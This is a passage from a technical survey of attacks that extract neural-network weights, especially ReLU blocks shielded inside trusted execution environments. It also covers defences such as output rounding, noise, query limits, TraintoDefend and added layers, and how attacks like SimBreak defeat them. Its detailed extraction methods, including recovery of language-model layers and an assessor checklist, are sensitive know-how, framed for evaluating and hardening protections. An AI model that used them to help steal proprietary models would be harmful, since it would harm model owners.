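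The long steps in the table may cross another neuron's hyperplane. From (0, 1), a step of up to about 0.89 in any direction is safe, because that is the distance to the second neuron's line. With 8-bit outputs, a step of that length lets an attacker measure the bend to within about 1% along u₁ and 3% along u₂. That would be precise enough to identify the neuron but not to recover a second hidden layer behind it. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the safe steps are usually much shorter.

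The attacker can partly avoid this conflict by measuring slopes away from the bend. On the line u₂ = 1, the example's output rises from 0 to 6 between u₁ = 0 and u₁ = 1, a rise of 255 gaps. The attacker can misjudge this rise by at most one gap, so the measured slope of 6 is accurate to within 0.4%. The jump is this slope minus the slope on the other side of the bend, which is 0.

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja built an attack based on this idea in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. They define N-bit rounding by a gap of 2¹⁻ᴺ between adjacent rounded values, whatever the range of the outputs. The attack widens the measuring window until the output changes by 64 gaps or a neuron switches inside the window, and it abandons a point if the output can't be made to change by at least 4 gaps. Tested on six small networks with one hidden layer, it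 worked on all six at 20 bits, five at 18 bits, one at 16 bits and none below that. The original 2020 program never worked at 32 bits or fewer.

Their results don't settle whether 8-bit rounding is safe, although they conclude that it is. In a single run on a 10-15-15-1 network, the attack worked at 8 bits with an output error of about 11%. Their threshold for success is generous, allowing an average error of up to half the average output. But their networks had only one output, which may understate the risk. A shielded block may have hundreds of outputs, and the same bend appears in each with a different rounding error. If the errors are independent and the bend is equally strong in every output, averaging over 256 outputs reduces the typical error by a factor of 16.

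*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that critical-point attacks don't apply to its 16-bit convolutional networks, partly because the attacks rely on high precision. This reason is reasonable for a large network seen only from outside, but it doesn't apply to a small block with visible outputs, since Zheng, Chen and Dong's attack on single Transformer blocks worked in both 16-bit formats.

### When regression is the better tool

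If the linear pieces are too short to span several gaps, the attacker can't use slopes and should instead fit the weights to many rounded samples at once. This is also the better method for a block with a single linear layer, at any precision. When the outputs spread over many gaps, the rounding error behaves like random noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 gaps, or 0.0068 for the 8-bit format above. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, N samples determine each weight to within about 0.0068/√N. With 10,000 samples, the typical error is 0.00007, so rounding the outputs to 8 bits hardly protects a single layer.

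Regression also suits observed-input access, because the samples don't have to lie near any particular point. It works poorly in directions where the reachable inputs hardly vary, but errors in those directions have little effect on a copy that receives the same inputs.

Li and colleagues used this method on the language models Pythia-70m and GPT-2. They put the shuffled values into a consistent order, then solved a linear system for each layer's weights. The queries cost about one dollar in total. The recovered weights compute the same function as the originals, though their rows and columns are in a different order.

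With a hidden ReLU layer, the fit is no longer linear. The attacker has to adjust both layers together by gradient descent, which may converge to a wrong solution. Weights from the slope measurements are a good starting point even if they are off by several percent.

### Layers at the start, middle or end

Critical-point attacks and regression both need matching pairs of the block's inputs and outputs. Whether the owner can see these pairs depends mainly on where the block sits and what the TEE masks. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) compared five kinds of partition in *No Privacy Left Outside* and tested one example of each.

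Serdab shields the layers nearest the input, which were the first four in the test. The attacker chooses the image and sees the shielded block's output, which passes unmasked to the exposed later layers, so the attacker can collect exact input-output pairs. No exposed layers come before the block, so only the image format restricts its inputs. This layout is closest to the attacker's best case, though the attacker still has to deal with the hidden layers inside the block.

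DarkneTZ shields the layers nearest the output. In the test, it shielded only the final classification layer. The owner sees what enters the shielded block but gets back only a label. A single linear layer is still relatively easy to recover if the attacker can choose its input. Two classes tie on a flat boundary. With two inputs, this could be the line 3u₁ − u₂ + 1 = 0, which the tie points (0, 1) and (1, 4) determine. With 512 inputs, the attacker needs 512 tie points for a pair of classes, or about 15,000 queries at 30 queries per point. Comparing several pairs of classes then determines the relative scales. If the TEE also holds hidden ReLU layers, label-only extraction takes much more work.

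SOTER shields a randomly chosen 20% of the layers. It multiplies each exposed layer by a secret number but, according to Saini and colleagues, does not mask the inputs of these layers. The owner can therefore often see what enters and leaves a shielded layer in the middle of the network, up to an unknown scaling factor.

### Masked work outside the TEE

Slalom runs the non-linear layers in the TEE and the matrix multiplications on the GPU. The non-linear layers account for about 1.5% of the computation in the image classifier VGG16. To hide a layer's input x from the GPU, the TEE adds a random vector r, receives (x + r)W back, and subtracts rW, which it has calculated in advance. Masks like this hide a value completely only in modular integer arithmetic, so designs that use them have to round values to integers first.

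Slalom protects the user's data from the owner of the hardware, who already has the weights W and so has no need to extract them. Later designs used the same pattern with secret weights, so they also have to disguise the weights they send to the GPU. One of them, ShadowNet, transforms and reorders its convolution kernels, but Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the disguised weights.

ArrowCloak disguises each weight vector by rescaling it and adding a multiple of a secret direction that all the vectors in a layer share. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* shows how to estimate this direction from the whole matrix and remove it. The attacker then matches what is left to the public model from which the secret model was trained. The attack found at least 99.92% of the matches without any queries, and the copied classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. An attacker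 who can read disguised weights may therefore not need paired values.

Masks also have to be new for each input. Calculating rW for a new r takes as long as the work the TEE is meant to offload, so some systems store a few masks with their results and combine them at random. If every mask is a multiple of (1, 1, 0), for example, the vector (5, 2, 7) becomes (5 + c, 2 + c, 7), and the owner can still read the third value and the difference between the first two. Saini and colleagues used this weakness against the TransLinkGuard design and recovered one layer's secrets from a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes.

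Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, avoids disguised weights. It adds small pieces, called slices, to a public model and trains them on the private data. The slices stay inside the TEE, and the GPU multiplies only by public weights. The values sent to the GPU are rounded to 8 bits and masked differently each time. The owner sees no usable pairs and gets only the final label.

*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) saves time by masking only some of the values that cross the boundary, chosen by how much they reveal about whether a given example was in the training data. This criterion doesn't measure what the values reveal about the weights. An unmasked value could still be the exact input or output of a shielded layer, so a deployment of TensorShield needs checking for exact input-output pairs.

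*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the entire disguised model outside the TEE. The TEE only masks the model's input, unmasks its result and returns a label. *Amulet* allows the attacker any number of queries with any inputs, but isn't designed to stop attacks that use only these queries and labels. An attacker who can't break the disguise is left with label-only extraction of the complete model.

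| Design | Inside the TEE | What the owner sees | Exact pairs for secret layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serdab | first layers | model input, unmasked block output | yes |
| DarkneTZ | last layers | unmasked block input, label | input only |
| SOTER | random layers | unmasked inputs of exposed layers | often, up to a factor |
| Slalom | non-linear layers | all weights, masked values | no secret weights |
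| TEESlice | private slices, non-linear layers | public weights, masked 8-bit values, label | no |
| TensorShield | selected layers | masked and unmasked values, label | possibly |
| Amulet | masking and unmasking | disguised weights and values, label | no |

### How partition papers measure theft

Researchers have mostly tested these designs against attackers who train a substitute model, not attackers who try to recover the exact weights. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker starts with a public model, replaces its layers with any exposed ones from the victim, and trains the result on labels obtained from the victim. The number of queries is less than 1% of the training set's size, or fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measure theft by the substitute's accuracy.

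For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 95.9% with no protection and 19.9% with the whole model in the TEE. It reached 93.9% against Serdab, 87.6% against DarkneTZ and 31.4% against TEESlice. Designs that shield early, middle or late layers would have needed to run 82% to 95% of the computation inside the TEE, on average, to reduce theft to the level of full shielding.

These results show that exposed layers greatly help a thief. They provide little evidence about whether a thief could calculate the hidden weights, because 500 labels are far too few for any attack of that kind. Even the simple attack on a final layer described above needs thousands of queries. Zhang and colleagues also tried up to 30,000 queries against TEESlice and found no significant difference from full shielding, but they again tested only trained substitutes. Sun and colleagues use the same 1% limit. In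 *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) give the attacker up to 10% of the training data and also measure theft by training a substitute.

Nobody appears to have published a critical-point attack on a TEE partition, although there is plenty of research on protecting models on devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defenses address model theft. But this research has hardly overlapped with the work on critical-point attacks. For example, *TZ-LLM* (2025), which keeps a language model's internal values secret as well as its weights, explicitly leaves cryptographic attacks out of its scope.

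In the closest experiment, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (*Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, 2025) attacked a small network that ran entirely inside Intel's SGX, without using its outputs. Software that computes exponentials takes a different path when the exponent passes certain fixed thresholds, one near 88.7. The machine's owner can see which memory pages the program uses and so tell which path it took. A binary search then finds the input where a neuron reaches one of these thresholds.

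Suppose a neuron computes 4x + 2. It reaches 88.7 at x = 21.675 and −88.7 at x = −22.675, and these two crossings give both the weight and the bias. The nonzero thresholds determine their scale, which a ReLU's critical point cannot do because its threshold is zero. Spielman and colleagues recovered all first-layer weights and biases of a network with 11 inputs, with an average error below 1% after about 20 runs per weight. Their method mainly targets activation functions that use exponentials, such as the sigmoid, but they warn that a ReLU may leak in the same way if its code branches. Most partition papers exclude such side channels from their threat models.

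### Checklist for an assessor

1. List every value and weight that the owner can read, including GPU memory, and note whether it is plain, rounded, masked or disguised.
2. Look for layers or blocks whose input and output are both readable. If only the final label is available on one side, estimate the cost of a label-only attack.
3. Hand the TEE a vector that the exposed layers could not have produced. If it returns a normal result, assume chosen-input access.
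4. Count the hidden ReLU layers between readable values. With none, try regression first.
5. Compare the gap between readable outputs with how much the output changes within one linear region. If it changes by only a few gaps, use regression instead of slopes.
6. Send the same input many times and subtract the masked vectors from each other. If the differences span only a few dimensions, the system is reusing its masks.
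7. Find out whether the TEE itself limits the number of queries. A limit in ordinary software doesn't bind the device's owner.
8. Attack a test block with known weights, and compare the copy's outputs with the original's on reachable inputs and on arbitrary ones. A trained substitute's accuracy can't replace this test.
9. Check whether the code for the activation functions branches or reads different memory depending on its input.

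## Defences and how they have fared

Carlini and colleagues tested no defences in 2020, but named three that would easily stop their attack: detecting it while it runs, adding noise to the computation, and returning only the label. Researchers have since found ways to extract networks from labels alone. Noise and detection appear to be untested against current attacks. Two other defences change the network itself; one makes its neurons similar and the other adds layers.

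| Defense | Step it disturbs | Cost | Best known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting or limiting queries | every step that needs queries | may block heavy users | spreading the queries out (untested) |
| Rounded outputs | measuring bends | small output errors | longer steps |
| Labels only | finding and measuring bends | users lose the scores | following the decision boundary |
| Random noise | measuring bends | less accurate outputs | averaging (untested) |
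| Similar neurons | grouping measurements | accuracy changes by less than one point | a stricter comparison |
| Added layers | separating layers | extra computation, usually little accuracy | extracting the added layers too (untested) |

### Detecting and limiting queries

A provider who stores recent queries could look for patterns that distinguish extraction from ordinary use. Many extraction queries lie on straight lines far outside the range of real images, and thousands lie a tiny step from the same critical point. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, lists several detection schemes, but they predate the attacks on deep networks. An attacker could also try to hide the patterns by shuffling the queries, mixing them with ordinary images and sending them from many accounts. Attack papers rarely consider detection or evasion. *Breaking TraintoDefend via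 Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, for example, explicitly excludes query filtering, rate limits and monitoring.

With a limit of 100,000 queries a day per account, the 2020 attack on the 784-128-1 network would take a month. Liu and colleagues' attack on eight hidden layers of width 8 would take about eight years, and the label-only attack on six layers of width 16 would take 2,900 years. An attacker with a thousand accounts could complete the label-only attack in about three years.

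Query limits work best alongside another defence that increases the number of queries each measurement needs. Noman and colleagues suggest combining limits with rounded outputs. On an 80-40-1 network, which has only about 3,300 parameters, their attack needed 7.7 million queries with 32-bit outputs and 12.2 million with 18-bit outputs, the coarsest rounding at which it still worked.

### Rounding the outputs or returning only labels

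Rounding a model's outputs is an old defence. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), rounding class probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened an attack that solved equations for a model's parameters, but the attack still did far better than training a copy on the model's labels.

Rounding a network's outputs finely stops the original 2020 program for critical-point attacks, but not critical-point attacks that take longer steps. The rounding affects users little. Noman and colleagues measured an average relative output error of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 16 bits and 0.1% at 8 bits. Rounding the weights instead protects even less. The original program still worked with 16-bit weights, because a network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, and it failed only at 8 bits.

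Returning only the label is no longer a complete defence, but it still makes extraction far slower. The drawback is that users lose the confidence scores.

### Why averaging defeats some kinds of noise

Suppose a provider adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every output. At the running example's critical point (0, 1), a step of 0.01 along x₁ gives a second difference of 0.06. The second difference combines three noisy outputs and counts one of them twice, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024. That is 40% of the value being measured, which makes a single measurement too imprecise to be of much use.

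The attacker can repeat the three queries and average the results. If the errors are independent, averaging N measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so about 1,700 repetitions reduce the error to 1%. A step of 0.1 makes the signal ten times stronger, so 17 repetitions are enough.

Each additional digit of precision takes 100 times as many queries. Reducing the error to one in a million would take 1.7 billion repetitions for this one measurement, even with the longer step. Since errors grow from layer to layer, noise should protect deep layers far better than the first.

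Noise also makes it harder to tell whether a long step has crossed another neuron's hyperplane. Abad and colleagues had this problem with 32-bit rounding errors. Around half of the long steps that their check accepted had in fact crossed another hyperplane, and the recovered weights were more than ten times less accurate than with short steps.

A provider could calculate the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always returns the same error and repeating a query doesn't help. But the attacker can query many different inputs in the same linear region and fit one affine function to the outputs, which averages out errors that vary independently from input to input. If the noise instead varies smoothly, it has almost the same slope on both sides of a critical hyperplane, so it nearly cancels when the attacker subtracts the slope on one side from the slope on the other.

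Random rounding can reveal more than ordinary rounding. If the true output is 30% of the way from one rounding level to the next, ordinary rounding always returns the lower level. Random rounding returns the upper level 30% of the time, so averaging over many repeated queries reveals where the output lies between the two. Noman and colleagues make this argument about averaging but didn't test it.

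A provider could also add the noise before a ReLU. The averaged output then curves smoothly near the critical point instead of bending sharply. A few standard deviations to either side, the average slopes are nearly the same as without noise, so an attacker could compare them, much as Asselineau and colleagues do for smooth activation functions.

### Training neurons to be similar

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defense designed specifically against critical-point attacks. Their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty to the training loss:

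loss = ordinary loss + λ · (sum of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² over the chosen pairs of neurons).

For the running example's two neurons, (3, −1) and (1, 2), the sum is 2² + 3² = 13. Training reduces it by moving the weight vectors closer together, and λ sets how much this matters compared with accuracy. The developer can apply the penalty to the first layer only, since an attacker must recover that layer before the others. The trained network runs as fast as one trained without the penalty.

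One defence relies on similar neurons switching at the same inputs, so that the attacker measures a mixture of their weights. Kurian and Aysu tested it on 13 small networks. Foerster and colleagues' attack extracted the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but had not extracted the protected ones after 48 hours. On MNIST, the defence changed accuracy by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points.

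The explanation of why this works has a gap. Its example is two identical neurons, whose combined bend is supposed to give a wrong signature. The signature is actually correct, because the sum of two multiples of the same vector is another multiple of that vector. The attacker can replace both neurons with one.

Neurons that are similar but not identical usually switch at different inputs. Suppose the second neuron had weights (3.1, −1) and bias 1, almost the same as the first neuron's (3, −1) and 1. At (1, 4) the first neuron's value is zero and the second's is 0.1. A step along x₁ has to be longer than 0.032 to make the second neuron switch too, so a step of 0.01 measures the first neuron alone.

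Kurian and Aysu also calculated the probability that a random input falls between two neurons' hyperplanes. For one network with eight hidden layers, the defense reduced this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017. The probability doesn't measure the attacker's chance of success, because the attacker chooses the inputs and only needs a critical point with enough room for a short step.

### How SimBreak separates similar neurons

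The November 2026 attack, SimBreak, came from checking which step of the old attack had failed. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* reports testing 1,571 directions around each critical point in six protected networks. With steps of up to about 0.00003, no test made two first-layer neurons switch together. Even with a step of 0.001, at most 3.4% of tests did in any network.

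The measurements were therefore sound, but the old grouping rule, which needs only about ten matching entries, combined measurements from different neurons. In each of the four networks whose groupings the paper reports, the rule put every first-layer neuron in the same group. It made no such errors in the unprotected versions.

SimBreak compares all the entries. For example, the vectors p = (1, 2, 5, −3) and q = (1, 2, 4, −2) agree in their first two entries. The multiple of q closest to p is 1.24q, and the remaining difference is 12% of p's length. Two accurate measurements of the same neuron would leave almost no difference, so SimBreak treats p and q as different neurons. It then applies the same scale factor to the biases, which distinguishes neurons with parallel hyperplanes.

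With the old rule, the attack recovered none of the first-layer signatures in the six protected networks. With SimBreak, it recovered all of them.

| Protected network | Wrong links under the old rule | Critical points used by SimBreak | Largest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-8⁽²⁾-1 | 83 | 27 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784-16⁽²⁾-1 | 337 | 52 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784-32⁽²⁾-1 | 12,338 | 97 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784-64⁽²⁾-1 | 50,074 | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
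| 784-16⁽³⁾-1 | not reported | 50 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | not reported | 56 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

These experiments stopped at the first layer's signatures and didn't recover signs, later layers or a working copy of the network. The neuron wiggle also has more difficulty finding the signs of similar neurons, so the defense may still hinder that step. But these first layers have far more inputs than neurons, so the system of equations should still give the signs if the signatures are precise enough. The tests also left out the strongest penalties. Kurian and Aysu used λ = 0.1 for networks of width 64 and 128 trained on random data, but at most 10⁻⁶ for the MNIST networks that SimBreak attacked.

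### Adding layers that change almost nothing

Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, insert a small convolutional network between two layers of the original network. The inserted network returns nearly the same values it receives, but its ReLUs create new critical points. An attacker has to separate these from the original network's critical points and recover more layers.

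Chabanne and colleagues train the inserted network to return its input plus a fixed pattern of random noise, because a network that copies its input exactly may have ReLUs that never switch. For example, ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x whenever x is above −10. If the values never fall that low, the ReLU never switches and the attacker doesn't notice it. Chabanne and colleagues also keep the network's biases close to zero or remove them, so that it can't shift all the values away from the points where its ReLUs switch.

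In the experiments, the inserted network had four convolutional layers and acted on 256 values inside LeNet. Across 12 versions, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.13 percentage points to a loss of 2.5, and only two versions lost more than 0.3 points. The extra layers also add computation for every input.

Chabanne and colleagues tested their defence with 200 images that they had altered slightly to make the original network misclassify them. Between 12% and 39% of these no longer fooled the protected versions with one inserted network. This shows that the decision boundaries moved, but it gives little evidence of how much harder the weights are to recover, because the researchers didn't run an extraction attack on the protected versions.

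An attacker can extract the added layers along with the rest of the network instead of removing them, because a copy that includes them is still correct. The four layers have about 1,800 neurons but only 300 weights apart from biases, since convolutions reuse their kernels. Hiding the layers' existence also offers little protection, because Shen and colleagues recover fully connected networks of unknown architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional ones. The added depth may still help, because errors build up over more layers, but it needs testing against current attacks.

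### What still makes sense for a shielded block

Returning only labels as a defence is an option only if the block includes the network's last layer, because any exposed layers after the block need its full output.

Noise also protects less when an attacker sees a whole output vector. If the noise is independent in each of 256 outputs and the bend is equally strong in all of them, one query gives as much information as 256 queries to a single output. Abad and colleagues saw a similar benefit with 32-bit rounding errors. Combining all the outputs instead of using one made the error in the recovered weight directions 13 to 18 times smaller, without extra queries. Noise strong enough to hide the weights may also disturb the exposed layers. Masks avoid this problem because the TEE can remove them.

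Running the block in 16-bit arithmetic interferes with critical-point measurements. In Abad and colleagues' tests, at most 2.4% of attempted crossings were usable, and for trained networks the typical recovered direction was at least 48 degrees off. But Zheng, Chen and Dong's attack on Transformer blocks showed that low precision alone is not a sufficient defence.

TraintoDefend makes neurons' incoming weights similar but leaves their outgoing weights free to differ. With one hidden layer, the attacker can measure both and use the outgoing weights to tell similar neurons apart. If two neurons switch within the same step, the jump in the slopes usually has rank two instead of one, so the attacker can detect the mixture and try a shorter step. TraintoDefend is a poor choice for a block with one hidden layer, though its remaining effect on signs may be useful elsewhere.

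Query limits have to run inside the TEE, with a counter that the owner can't reset. They suit a device that classifies a few images a day better than one that runs a language model, where every token is a query to a ReLU block. For a block with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 hidden neurons, the two Jacobians per neuron take about 134 million queries, not counting the search for critical points. A device that processes 1,000 tokens per second sends the block that many vectors in 37 hours of normal use.

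Adding layers could help more here than in a network that is already deep. Four extra ReLU layers inside the TEE would raise a block's hidden depth from one to five, so the attacker would again face the difficulties of recovering a deep network. Shielding more of the model's own layers would also add depth without changing its accuracy, but both options require more computation inside the TEE. Masking the values at the boundary with fresh masks each time is the stronger protection, because it denies the attacker exact input-output pairs. Query limits and extra depth are best used as additional obstacles in case some pairs still leak.
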